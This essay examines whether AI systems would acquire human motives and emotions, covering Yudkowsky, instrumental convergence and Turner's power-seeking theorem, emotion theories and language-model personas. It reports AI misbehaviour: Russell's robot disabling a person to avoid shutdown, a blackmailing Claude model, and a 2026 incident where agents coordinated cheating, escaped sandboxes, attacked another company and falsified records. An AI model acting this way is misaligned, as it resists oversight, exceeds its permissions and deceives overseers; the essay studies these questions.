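Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to selfishness. Human instincts centre on the person who has them because selection acts mainly on individuals. A designed AI could care about the people around it without caring about itself. Asked about its own welfare, it would reply, "The welfare of what?" It would still keep itself in working order as a means of helping those people, much as a writer looks after a laptop.

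Yudkowsky's AI would not have the inner conflict of a generous person, who often has to overcome a selfish impulse. He describes selfishness as something that evolution added to minds, so an AI without it would have nothing to suppress. The AI he proposes would want only one thing for its own sake, to benefit people, and would value every other goal only as a means to that. If a goal stopped serving this purpose, the AI would stop wanting it, whereas a dieter stays hungry even after deciding that eating would be bad for him.

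### Four candidates for chief

Yudkowsky also expected an artificial mind to be free of self-serving beliefs. He imagines four equally able people who want to lead a hunter-gatherer tribe. The first admits he wants the perks. The second wants to serve the tribe and expects to do about as well as anyone else. The third also wants to serve, and sincerely but wrongly believes he would do far better than his rivals. The fourth wants the perks and lies about how well she would do.

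Nobody has a reason to back a candidate who admits to wanting the perks of office, and a modest candidate has nothing special to promise. A liar can promise a great deal, but people have evolved to detect lies. A candidate who sincerely overrates himself can make the same promises and believe them, so he wins, and over many generations selection favours people like him. This is essentially Trivers's theory of self-deception, applied to politics.

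For selection to produce the same bias in an AI, Yudkowsky says, three conditions would have to hold:

- There are *social situations*, in which the AIs can compete and cooperate.
- There are *political situations*, in which they can lie or tell the truth.
- They have the equivalent of *facial features*: outward signs that vary with how strongly they believe what they are saying, and that are hard to fake.

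He thought these conditions could not come about by accident, and that creating them on purpose would be extraordinarily reckless. Without them, he argued, an AI would be as likely to slant its beliefs in favour of a random tadpole as in its own favour. He allowed that malfunctions that make a mind overvalue some part of itself may be more common than ones involving tadpoles, because the mind's own parts are more readily available.

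He lists this freedom from bias among the advantages of AI. Human geniuses tend to make one or two breakthroughs and then defend them against all further progress, until a younger generation takes over. A mind of equal ability that "doesn't age and doesn't rationalize" could go through the whole cycle by itself. He also argues that a hostile AI might try to exterminate humanity, but would not make speeches to justify itself by claiming that humans, like the dinosaurs, had had their time.

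The story of the four candidates shows only that a mind without a political past would lack one cause of rationalisation. An AI could still have some of the other causes described in the previous chapter, such as the habit of looking for reasons to support what one already believes, because they do not depend on an audience.

### Ambition as projection

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, argues that people who worry about ambitious machines are attributing human traits to them without evidence. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal comes from elsewhere: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He attributes despots' desire to dominate to circuits that natural selection shaped in one species of primate. He finds it telling that few people who predict disaster imagine an AI developing "along female lines", able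 to solve any problem but with no wish to dominate anyone.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They argue that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do, and that people confuse the two because they went together in our own evolutionary history. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. AI didn't have to survive natural selection, they say, so it never needed a survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people set.

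Tooby went further, comparing the AI systems of 2015 to Buddhas, teachers who contemplate without desire and are free from suffering. He thought it would be insane to turn them into creatures "seething with desire" and able to act, since people already face enough conflicting demands. Edge's *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence* most plainly states the underlying assumption that only a fully Darwinian process could give any creature purposes of its own in the way people have them.

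Some of the reassurance in these essays depended on AI staying weak or improving slowly. Pinker expected plenty of time to add safeguards because progress was "hype-defyingly slow", and Tooby's Buddhas could do little beyond running refineries and routing data. Developers have since built AI agents that write software and carry out long tasks on their own, so this part of the case no longer holds, though the argument about where motives come from does not depend on AI being weak or slow to improve.

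A more basic problem is that evolution need not be the only thing that can produce a survival instinct, as the AI researcher Alexander Turner notes in a *review of debate on instrumental convergence*. Similarly, rain is not the only thing that can make a street wet. Turner thinks the article does raise one good question: why would people, who choose an AI's objective, choose one that rewards it for seeking power?

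### Ambition without emotion

A standard argument, made by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008, is that any system with goals will tend to protect itself, acquire resources and improve itself, because doing so helps with almost any goal. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless something counteracts them. His best-known claim is that AIs will probably go after resources the way human sociopaths would, unless their goals rule this out. Waser (2014) quotes this claim in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* in order to dispute it.

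The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in 2012. Some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These are instrumental goals, and the thesis that very different agents would share them is called *instrumental convergence*.

Zador and LeCun's article started a public argument on Facebook, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave an example of a robot that would disable a person without needing hatred, fear or pride. The robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance that a person will switch it off first, and it has a button that disables the person. If the reward is 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1%, the robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is the best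 policy. The same is true however small the chance is, as long as it isn't zero.

Zador replied that disabling people is risky because they retaliate. In the example, if pressing the button carried more than a 1% risk of stopping the robot from getting the coffee, the robot would do better to leave the person alone. LeCun said that only a very foolish designer would leave out a term that penalises harm to people, and in this example any penalty worth more than 0.01 of a coffee would be enough. Russell thought the hard part was specifying everything that matters. He pointed out that social media companies had already given very powerful systems the wrong objective, maximising clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had noticed the problem and changed the objective.

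The example shows that planning alone can produce behaviour that looks like ambition, but also that this behaviour is very different from human ambition. As LeCun observed, the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. Human ambition can last long after it serves any purpose, as when a retired politician still wants to matter.

Yudkowsky had drawn the same distinction in 2001. He expected any sufficiently intelligent AI to discover the value of alliances for itself, even if its ultimate goal was to build a 200-foot cheesecake. He did not expect it to discover the kind of friendship that lasts after it stops being useful, which he thought programmers would have to add.

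### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give a proof rather than such examples. They model the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward. In each state the agent chooses an action, which moves it to another state. A *policy* specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

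They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power that a state *s* gives, they imagine many different ways of assigning rewards, work out the best total the agent could collect from *s* under each one, and take the average:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the best total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. R(s) is the reward for *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and can't change that reward. γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives later rewards relative to earlier ones. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

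Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever and gets that state's reward, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there will choose the one with the higher reward, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

The theorem applies to any set of rewards and covers every way of shuffling them among the states, so the rewards don't have to be random. Imagine an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward and can end up in one of three places: shutdown, room A or room B. The rewards are 3, 1 and 0 in some order. Shutdown has the 3 in only two of the six possible orders. In the other four, the agent does better by staying on. With a hundred possible endings, shutdown would be best in only one order in a hundred.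 Turner and colleagues prove a general version for environments with the right symmetries. If one choice leaves open a copy of all the options that another does, plus some more, then most shufflings favour the choice with more options. In Pac-Man, for example, it tends to be optimal to avoid the ghosts even if the rewards have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

Turner and colleagues' proof covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, and it gives equal weight to every way of reassigning rewards to states. They acknowledge that real systems are rarely optimal and that designers try to choose good rewards rather than picking them at random. They conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

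### From the theorem to real systems

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks this result is far from enough to show that AI systems will try to take control from humanity. He says Bostrom's statement conflates the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals with the claim that the agent will pursue power. Thorstad could use more money for many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several values may turn down something useful because it conflicts too much with its other values.

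He also questions whether a result about shuffled rewards applies to a particular agent, which pursues the rewards it actually has. If an agent values shutdown most, it will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its values would have made it stay on. To turn the theorem into a prediction, someone would have to show that training produces goals in a way that resembles shuffling.

Thorstad illustrates the difficulty with a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move among these states but never leave them. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most shufflings favour going there, so perhaps engineers could make dangerous agents safe by offering them Dreamland. If that seems absurd, it is because a sensible agent would see that the states are all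 much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would want.

Other critics accept more of the thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) objects that the theorems assume a particular kind of goal, a sum of rewards collected over time. It then tries to state the "kernel of truth" in instrumental convergence for agents in general, without defending the claim that power-seeking makes advanced AI catastrophically dangerous. Turner now considers one of his own starting points, that a reward sets a system's goals, to be a misconception. In training, a reward changes the network's parameters, and the resulting network may not pursue reward at all.

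Thorstad offers an exchange with the language model GPT-4o as evidence that modern systems weigh several values. He asked what it would do if its only aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained why. This shows that the model understands the moral point. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do, since the early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that resorted to blackmail could surely have explained why blackmail is wrong.

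A more informative incident occurred in 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on computer security tasks, some of which were impossible to solve honestly because of a mistake. In August, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported that more than 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate cheating. Hundreds had broken out of their restricted environments, and agents had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said that the agents also worked hard to get better internet access because it might be generally useful to the group.

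Acquiring a resource before having any specific use for it is what Omohundro predicted. Some agents also gave up their own environments to pass information to others. A survival instinct would not easily explain that, but it makes sense if survival is only a means. The agents did not show enough restraint to avoid harming another company, although what they did was far from an attempt to disempower humanity. The incident cannot show that planning alone was responsible, because the agents had learned from human text, which is full of people who pool resources and make sacrifices for a team.

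### Minds that learn from people

Yudkowsky's argument was about a mind that engineers design, with goals they write down. Language models instead get much of their behaviour from human text. This doesn't refute the argument, because its conclusion always made an exception for motives that somebody puts in. But developers who train a model on billions of pages by angry, proud and frightened people may be putting in many such motives without meaning to.

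In a footnote, Yudkowsky came close to anticipating this. He thought a fairly stupid AI might find the answer "punch back" in its memory of human literature. But it would have no sense of when the response was appropriate, so it might instead try to strangle the attacker, or burst into tears and accuse him of not loving it any more. The Claude model that told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer made a similar mistake, giving a human response that made no sense in its situation. But today's models usually respond in ways that suit the context.

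Yudkowsky later answered that a system does not become like people by imitating them. If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, says that AIs "don't even need to be human-like" to be great at imitating humans. On this view, it would be foolish to infer from a model's skill at imitation that it has human characteristics, including wants. An actor can play a jealous husband convincingly without being jealous, and a novelist can write a murderer's thoughts.

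The comparison with actors supports this only in part. It shows that a convincing performance is poor evidence of the performer's inner state. But an actor playing jealousy still has to represent what a jealous man would notice and do, and if he never stopped acting, that representation would control everything he did. It would then be a functional emotion, which researchers can test for in a model by steering, as Anthropic did with the representation of "desperate". Yudkowsky and Soares's warning applies to people who judge a model by its text alone.

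### Whether human raters recreate the conditions

Post-training is a more direct test of Yudkowsky's claim that the conditions for self-serving belief could not arise by accident. In a common method, people compare a model's replies and training favours the kind they prefer, which is a form of selection by an audience.

His first condition, that there are social situations, holds at least in part, because each reply competes with others for a person's approval, as the candidates competed for the tribe's. His second, that it is possible to lie or tell the truth, also holds. Raters can't check everything, so a false reply that sounds good may beat a true one that doesn't. If raters prefer confident answers to hesitant ones, training will make the model sound confident whether or not it should.

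A model seems to lack one condition for self-deception, a hard-to-fake outward sign of belief. A person who lies may blush or hesitate, but a model can produce "I'm certain" just as easily when its internal state indicates doubt. If nothing gives the speaker away, an insincere boast works as well as a sincere one, so believing it brings no special advantage. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, approval from raters should therefore encourage flattery and bluffing more than self-deception. The OpenAI incident fits this pattern, since the agents believed that an automated evaluator would inspect their records and some of them falsified those records.

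Developers could supply the missing condition by accident. Researchers can now read some of a model's internal states, which are much harder to fake than words. If a developer penalised a model whenever its activations showed that it was saying something it represented as false, the model could avoid the penalty by becoming honest. It could also come to represent the convenient claim as true, as the third candidate did to win over his tribe.

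Training still differs greatly from human evolution, since it adjusts a single network in small steps, with no bodies, offspring or rival families. Yudkowsky considered a similar case, in which engineers breed AIs by keeping the ones that do best on tests of ability. He expected this to produce minds that care about solving the test problem, since caring about themselves would not raise their scores.

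An older program suggests that he was too confident. In 1983 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described Eurisko, a program that invented its own rules of thumb and scored each one by how valuable it had been. One rule quickly reached nearly the highest score possible. Lenat's team found that whenever the program made a promising discovery, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Waser uses the story to warn against letting an AI rewrite itself. It also shows that a process that rewards whatever gets credit can produce credit-stealing without tribes, politics or facial expressions. The rule was self-serving, though it wasn't deceiving itself, because it had no beliefs.

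### Pressures towards a human shape

Some writers think that machines will end up with human faults whatever their origin, because minds facing the same problems tend to reach the same solutions. Jeffery (2015), in *In Our Own Image*, imagines machines without racism, greed or violence, then asks what they would need to be useful among people. They would have to tell friends from strangers, which is the beginning of an in-group. They would have to predict how different kinds of people behave, which would lead them to form stereotypes. They would need emotions to respond well to other people's. And if other people's machines lied and cheated, ours would have to do some of the same to compete. Jeffery guesses that they would end up behaving as people do, fairly ethically most of the time but with occasional dishonesty when nobody seems to be looking.

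Each step is plausible, but few are necessary. A machine that has to recognise anger doesn't obviously have to become angry. It is useful to expect older people to have worse hearing on average. By Allport's definition, this expectation becomes prejudice only when someone refuses to change their mind about a particular old woman with excellent hearing, and that refusal isn't useful. The argument about competition is stronger because it doesn't depend on what any designer wants. A company whose negotiating agent never bluffs may lose business to one whose agent does.

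Yudkowsky holds that the space of possible minds is vast, so nobody can assume a new one will resemble ours. Waser replies that few of those minds would be stable, because evolution repeatedly produces the same solutions. He expects any AI with enough foresight to learn to cooperate, since an agent that ignores everyone else's interests does well only until "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". He acknowledges that a sufficiently powerful AI need not fear retaliation, so he proposes building in moral emotions such as guilt and shame, which the AI could not remove and which could overrule its calculations, as they do in people. This would create the kind of inner conflict that Yudkowsky wanted to design out.

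Blackmore (2015), in *The Next Replicator*, denies that engineers are in charge of the design. Phones, servers and programs spread when people find them useful and disappear when they don't, so in her view selection is already shaping how machines will think and what will motivate them. She is right that a built mind can have a history of selection, but what selection favours depends on the environment. A chatbot spreads if people like using it and its maker can afford to run it. Those conditions might favour charm, or a tendency to make users depend on it, but there is no reason for them to favour sexual jealousy or a fear of heights.

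*What to think about machines that think* (Bensinger, 2015) excerpts an essay in which the computer scientist Daniel Hillis predicts that thinking machines will be ambitious and hungry for power. He points out that people have long been building ambitious, partly independent things, such as governments and corporations. People designed these to serve the common good, but they developed goals of their own. A corporation can resist closure even though it has no adrenaline and had no childhood. But it is made up of people, so some of its ambition may be theirs. In the same collection, Joscha Bach expects AI's motives, at least at first, to be those of the organisations that use it.

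### Copied brains

The argument fails for a mind that engineers build by copying a human brain, because its design would still have evolved. The engineers would have to record the brain's neurons, their connections and enough of their chemistry to simulate how they behave. They would not have to understand the motives they were copying, just as someone can photocopy a letter in a language they cannot read.

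A simulated copy of a person would probably keep many motives that no longer served any purpose. She would not need to eat, but she would still get hungry if the simulation included the circuits that produce hunger. Some drives depend on signals from the body, such as hormones and the state of the stomach. If engineers simulated only some of these signals, she might lose some appetites and keep others. She might also go on deceiving herself in order to deceive others more convincingly, even if she no longer had a face that could give her away.

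A copy of the woman from the first chapter who is trying to give up cigarettes would wake up with the same craving and resolve to resist it. Unlike the original, the copy could ask engineers to remove the craving, if they could locate it.

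## Whether intelligence needs something like emotion

Yudkowsky thought a designer could leave most human emotions out of an AI, because they were products of evolution. An older view is that any capable mind with several goals and limited time needs states that function like emotions, whether it evolved or was designed. On this view, fear is partly a solution to a problem that a robot crossing a busy road would also face.

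### Simon's interrupt system

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that computer programs did not think as people do, because human thinking always involves some feeling and nearly always serves several motives at once. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, tried to show in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) how an information-processing theory of the mind could explain both features. He was writing about people, but his argument hardly depends on what the mind is made of.

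He assumes that the mind does only a few things at a time. In a tenth of a second, a person can work on perhaps seven familiar items. Such a mind works by running programs made of smaller programs. To walk to the 1400 block, someone repeatedly walks the length of a block and crosses an intersection, and walking a block is itself a series of steps. Each step serves the overall goal, so the system looks single-minded.

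A system can pursue more than one goal without emotion, as long as it has ways to stop working on each one. It might stop when it has achieved the goal, found something good enough, run out of time or tried every method without success. The next goal can wait in a queue until then. A single goal can also include many requirements. In Simon's example, a gentleman wants to satisfy his hunger, but with cooked beef that he got legally, and while wearing his dinner jacket.

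Some things can't wait in a queue. A man who smells smoke while writing a letter should not finish the letter first. Simon says that a mind in an unpredictable world therefore needs an interrupt system. Some process must watch for urgent conditions all or nearly all the time and be able to make the mind drop what it is doing. The mind may return to the old task later or abandon it.

Simon lists three triggers for interruption: outside events such as a loud noise, bodily needs such as hunger once it passes a threshold, and memories that cause anxiety. He identifies emotion with the interruption mechanism. In people, the mechanism also arouses the body and produces feelings, which he mostly sets aside. He admits that the theory probably doesn't explain the intense emotion of listening to music, since music need not interrupt anything.

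The theory predicts that emotion fades as a situation becomes familiar. A beginner on a bicycle keeps interrupting a conversation to look at the road, while an experienced cyclist can ride and talk at the same time. The theory also explains why people are so emotional about one another, since other people are the most active and unpredictable part of anyone's surroundings. A salesman finds customers less stressful once he can predict their reactions.

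An interrupt system can also do harm. If an alarm keeps sounding, it interrupts the response it set off, and the person never reacts in an organised way. A machine with the same design could also get stuck, unable to deal with the emergency or return to its work.

One of Simon's own examples suggests that interruption is not enough for emotion. EPAM, a program that simulated people learning nonsense syllables from a rotating drum, had a simple interrupt system. It could detect the drum turning and stop its current task to process the new syllable, but few people would describe this as being startled.

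### By-products and ways of thinking

In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) applied this kind of argument to machines. In their view, emotions result from interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions. When something fulfils or violates one motive, even in imagination, it can disrupt what the mind is doing to serve another. Suppose a robot guiding visitors around a museum learns that a child has wandered off. It calls a guard and decides that it can do nothing more until the tour ends. If thoughts of the missing child still keep interrupting its commentary, the robot is in a state much like worry.

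In *Emotions* (1990), Aaron Sloman says that the mechanisms an agent needs to handle urgent and conflicting motives can produce emotional states "incidentally". Simon, by contrast, sees emotion as the interrupt mechanism itself. For Sloman, an emotion is more like a traffic jam, which no engineer builds into a road but which the road makes possible. If he is right, a designer who wants a machine without emotions cannot simply leave them out, but would have to find a way for the machine to handle such motives without ever getting into emotional states.

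Sloman did not expect machines to have every human emotion. He thought a machine would also have to monitor its own states to feel an emotion. Feeling nauseous or startled would require a body like ours or a simulation of one. But a machine without much of a body could be excited at the prospect of a mathematical discovery and disappointed when the proof failed.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, went further and argued in *The Emotion Machine* (2006) that each emotion is a different way to think. In his account, the mind selects an emotion for a particular type of problem by turning some of its resources on and others off. An angry person, for example, acts faster and more forcefully but plans less carefully. Minsky had suggested in 1986 that the real question was whether machines could be intelligent without emotions.

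His account makes it almost inevitable that intelligent machines will have emotions, partly because it defines emotion so broadly. A chess program that considers fewer moves when its clock is running down has changed its way of thinking, but it has little else in common with a player whose hands are shaking.

### Patients who knew the bad decks

Simon, Sloman and Minsky argued about what a mind would need. The best-known evidence that people need emotion to make good decisions comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues, who studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. These patients kept most of their intelligence, but their emotional reactions were weak and they made poor decisions.

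Damasio's explanation is the *somatic marker hypothesis*. People learn from experience to associate possible outcomes with emotional reactions in the body. When they consider an option, the reaction returns as a warning or an encouragement, sometimes without their noticing. The brain can also imitate the reaction without involving the body.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, describe a card game that they used to test such patients. Players start with $2,000 in play money and take cards from four decks. Every card wins something, but some also carry a penalty. The game ends after 100 cards, though players don't know this in advance. The first ten cards in each deck pay as follows:

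| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, of $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one, of $250 | +$250 |

In an experiment published in 1997, the team stopped the game from time to time to ask players what they knew. They also measured the electrical conductance of each player's skin, which rises with slight sweating. Before healthy players could say which decks were good, they began to prefer those decks and to show a skin response in the five seconds before choosing a risky card. On average they had a hunch by about the 50th card and a confident understanding by about the 80th.

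The patients showed no such response before choosing, and they played badly. Several worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

### How much the healthy players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than the original questions revealed. They asked 20 players those questions and another 20 much more specific ones, such as what each deck would win or lose on average over ten cards. The second group's answers showed that players knew enough to guide their choices much earlier in the game. These players also described the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. Conscious knowledge could therefore explain why healthy people come to prefer the good decks, without hidden signals from the body.

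Tiago Maia and James McClelland did not measure skin responses, so they could not tell whether these came before conscious knowledge. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured skin responses and asked players after every ten cards what they knew. Most players knew enough to guide their choices after about 40 cards. Before that point, the researchers found no difference between the skin responses that preceded good and bad choices. This counts against the idea that players react physically to the bad decks before they consciously know which decks are bad.

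Healthy players are an imperfect standard of good judgement too. In *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) found that healthy players who had answered the original questions took an average of 27 cards from deck B and about 14 from deck A, although the two decks lose the same amount overall. Deck B pays without a penalty nine times out of ten, and people seem to like winning often. Chiu and colleagues conclude that the data support neither side, though players in both groups took more than half their cards from the good decks.

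Bechara and colleagues answered the criticism by pointing to patients who understood the game and still lost. They said their theory had never required emotional signals to come before knowledge. It required only that the signals help people act on what they know, which would explain why these patients lost.

Maia and McClelland offered another explanation, that the patients had trouble reversing a preference they had already learned. The bad decks pay more at first, so every player has to change their mind about them. Bechara and colleagues replied that changing course requires a "stop" signal, and that this signal is itself emotional. But if every signal that stops an action counts as an emotion, it is hard to imagine a result that would refute the theory. Their better answer was that the patients could change course, since they left a bad deck after a loss as healthy players did, but they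 went back to it sooner and more often.

Scientists also dispute whether emotion depends on the body. The review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) calls the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in producing emotions "rather overwhelming", and describes Damasio's hypothesis as a weakened version of a nineteenth-century theory. If the brain can evaluate options without relying on bodily responses such as sweating or a racing heart, then lacking a body would not by itself prevent a computer from doing the same.

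The patients provide good evidence that knowing which option is better and choosing it depend on partly separate processes in the human brain. They provide weaker evidence about minds in general, because a mind built differently may not need emotion to make choices. Bechara and colleagues also acknowledge that these patients make better decisions than healthy people on certain tasks, because emotion can mislead.

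### Value functions and built-in costs

AI researchers have now returned to the idea, using the vocabulary of *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by rewarding good results. A *value function* estimates how much reward a system can expect from its present situation onwards.

Suppose an AI agent is repairing a program and will get a reward of 1 if the program works at the end and 0 otherwise. It has succeeded 60% of the time from situations like its current one, so the value is 0.6. It then deletes a file. It has succeeded only 10% of the time from situations like the new one, so the value falls to 0.1. The drop of 0.5 is immediate evidence that deleting the file was a mistake. Without a value function, the agent would learn nothing until it had finished the job and failed, and even then the failure would not show which of its many steps caused it.

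Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, compared emotions to a value function in a November 2025 interview, Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He recalled reading about a man who had lost his emotions through brain damage. The man was still articulate and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever took this to suggest that human emotions adjust a person's value function in ways set by evolution. He thought a model might pick up something similar from pretraining, but was not sure.

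He also suggested that emotions are useful because they are simple. A complicated rule may work very well in the conditions it suits, while a simple one works tolerably in many, including ones our ancestors never met. A simple rule can still fail, as hunger does when it leads people to overeat where food is always within reach.

Comparing a value function to emotion leaves out part of what emotions do. A falling value indicates that things are going badly, but something else has to make the agent stop and look for the cause. Developers may also use a value function to decide how to adjust a model during training and discard the function afterward. A model trained this way need not have any state that rises and falls like hope while it works.

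Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a machine with a module that measures its discomfort from moment to moment, using costs that designers build in and learning cannot change. These costs might rise when the machine is damaged or its battery is low, and fall when it is around contented people. A second module, the critic, learns to predict the costs. The machine imagines the outcomes of possible actions and picks the action with the lowest expected cost. LeCun thought that such a machine would have the equivalent of emotions, with something like pain when a cost was high and something like fear when the critic predicted a high cost.

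A machine built to this plan would have conflicting motives whenever an action lowered one cost and raised another. A robot with a low battery might have to choose between recharging and staying with someone who needed help. It could decide by adding the costs together, but the result would depend on how heavily its designers had weighted each one.

### Reasoning in place of pain

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not need pain and pleasure as feedback, because deliberate reasoning could take their place. For example, a robot that breaks a glass by gripping it too hard could, without feeling pain, recognize that the action failed, lower its estimate of how well that grip works, look for the cause and hold the next glass more gently.

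Reasoning may even be a better way than pain to learn to avoid harm. The lessons learned from pain are crude, so a child bitten by one dog may come to fear all dogs. A mind that worked out that the dog bit because it was disturbed while eating could learn to leave dogs alone while they eat.

But Yudkowsky's AI still has to recognise that a broken glass is a bad result and judge how bad it is. He removes the suffering and the reflex but keeps the evaluation, so his view is closer to Sutskever's than it first appears. Sutskever concedes that a system without a value function can do anything it could do with one, "just more slowly". This supports Yudkowsky's claim that such feedback is dispensable in principle, but the slower speed also supports Simon, whose argument is about minds that are short of time.

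Yudkowsky answered the problem of limited time by arguing that processors are fast enough to work out each response as it is needed. This is convincing for a single punch, but less so for a machine that has thousands of things it could think about. The machine cannot reason carefully about all of them to find out which deserve careful reasoning, so it needs a way to direct its attention that takes less computation. Faster hardware helps, but a machine that trades against other machines, or defends a network from them, faces opponents that are just as fast.

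The signal needs little computation and could be very simple, though. Ordinary computers have long used interrupts, which let a key press pause the processor's current task, and they can use numbers to rank tasks by urgency. Such a signal becomes a functional emotion only if it affects the machine widely, as fear changes what a person notices, remembers and is willing to risk. Simon and Sloman give good reasons to expect some states like that in a capable machine, but they don't show that it must have them.

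These arguments give no reason to expect an AI to have the full set of human emotions. A robot that delivers medicine in a hospital has to notice when a patient falls and judge whether helping matters more than the delivery. If Simon is right about social life, many of its interrupts will concern people, because people are the hardest for it to predict. But it doesn't need to mind when a nurse prefers another robot, or take pride in having made the most deliveries. It would have those reactions only if it cared about its own standing, and neither the interrupts nor the evaluations require that.

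## How language models acquire emotions from human text

To predict what the characters in a story will do, a base model has to represent what they want and feel. If a letter to an airline begins, "This is the third time I have written to you," the next sentence will probably be curt, and a model that represents the writer as angry will predict it better than one that doesn't. The same is true for a guilty character in a novel or a frightened patient on a medical forum.

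Post-training then gives the model one character to play, the helpful assistant. Developers can't specify what that character should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it learned about people in pretraining. Sofroniew and colleagues think this may be why assistants behave emotionally even if nobody trained them to.

### The assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues call this account the persona selection model, where a persona is any character the model can portray. They argue that each training example is evidence about the Assistant, and makes the model more likely to portray the kind of character who would give that reply. This would explain why models trained to put security holes into code in response to ordinary requests also began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who sabotages a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways too. The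 wider change did not appear when the requests in the training examples asked for insecure code, since someone who writes it on request may only be following instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to how praising a child for playing a bully in a school play teaches the child to act, while praise for real bullying teaches the child to bully.

Emotional behaviour fits the account well. Claude models express distress when users keep asking for harmful content, and joy after finishing a difficult piece of debugging. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's training that directly rewards either. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did, which would be surprising if training had selected the trait for its usefulness.

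Models' internal activity also provides evidence. Anthropic describes a project that mapped the characters that several open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) can portray. The Assistant lies along a direction in the models' activity that is closely associated with helpful, professional people. According to Marks and colleagues, the same direction exists before post-training, before the model is trained to play the Assistant, and seems to represent human characters of that type.

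*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested more directly whether an assistant takes on the traits of human characters. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of the stories, the person seeking help becomes insulting, and the helper stays friendly but starts to give subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with users who insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. When the model was trained without those 100 stories, the rate after an insult was below 1%.

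In a second experiment, with a different model, the helper in the stories gave good advice about spreadsheets and never complained, but paused over the keys as if the work were unpleasant. After training on these stories, the model became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks, although no character had stated that preference. In further tests, models copied helpful characters more than dismissive ones, apparently because helpful characters were more like the Assistant. *Story Imprinting* notes a possible conflict with the persona selection model, since the stories contained no AI characters. Still, the experiments support the broader idea that an assistant's character can draw on human characters, including reactions that look like resentment or distaste.

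### Rival accounts

Marks and colleagues also consider an "actor", in addition to the shoggoth, the router and the operating system from the first chapter. The actor is a second human-like character who plays the Assistant and may distort the part for its own reasons. Another possibility is that the model is telling a story, whose plot could lead a helpful assistant to a bad outcome it didn't intend.

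If the model were a shoggoth with its own purposes, those purposes might show when it wasn't playing the Assistant. Marks and colleagues find that post-trained models given ordinary documents mostly continue them as base models would, which counts against the strongest version of that view. But in one exception, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a probability puzzle, which Claude likes, and a plan to poison a city's water, which it doesn't, and had the model continue the user's text rather than reply. It made the coin land on the puzzle 88% of the time and on the poisoning 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the tasks it liked, while the base model was usually close to even. A character's preferences should affect only the character's own lines, so something outside the Assistant seems to share them.

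*On the functional self of LLMs* suggests that models develop a deeper character, with lasting beliefs and values, which the assistant role influences but does not fully determine. For example, when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other, they drift into a "spiritual bliss" that has little to do with assisting users.

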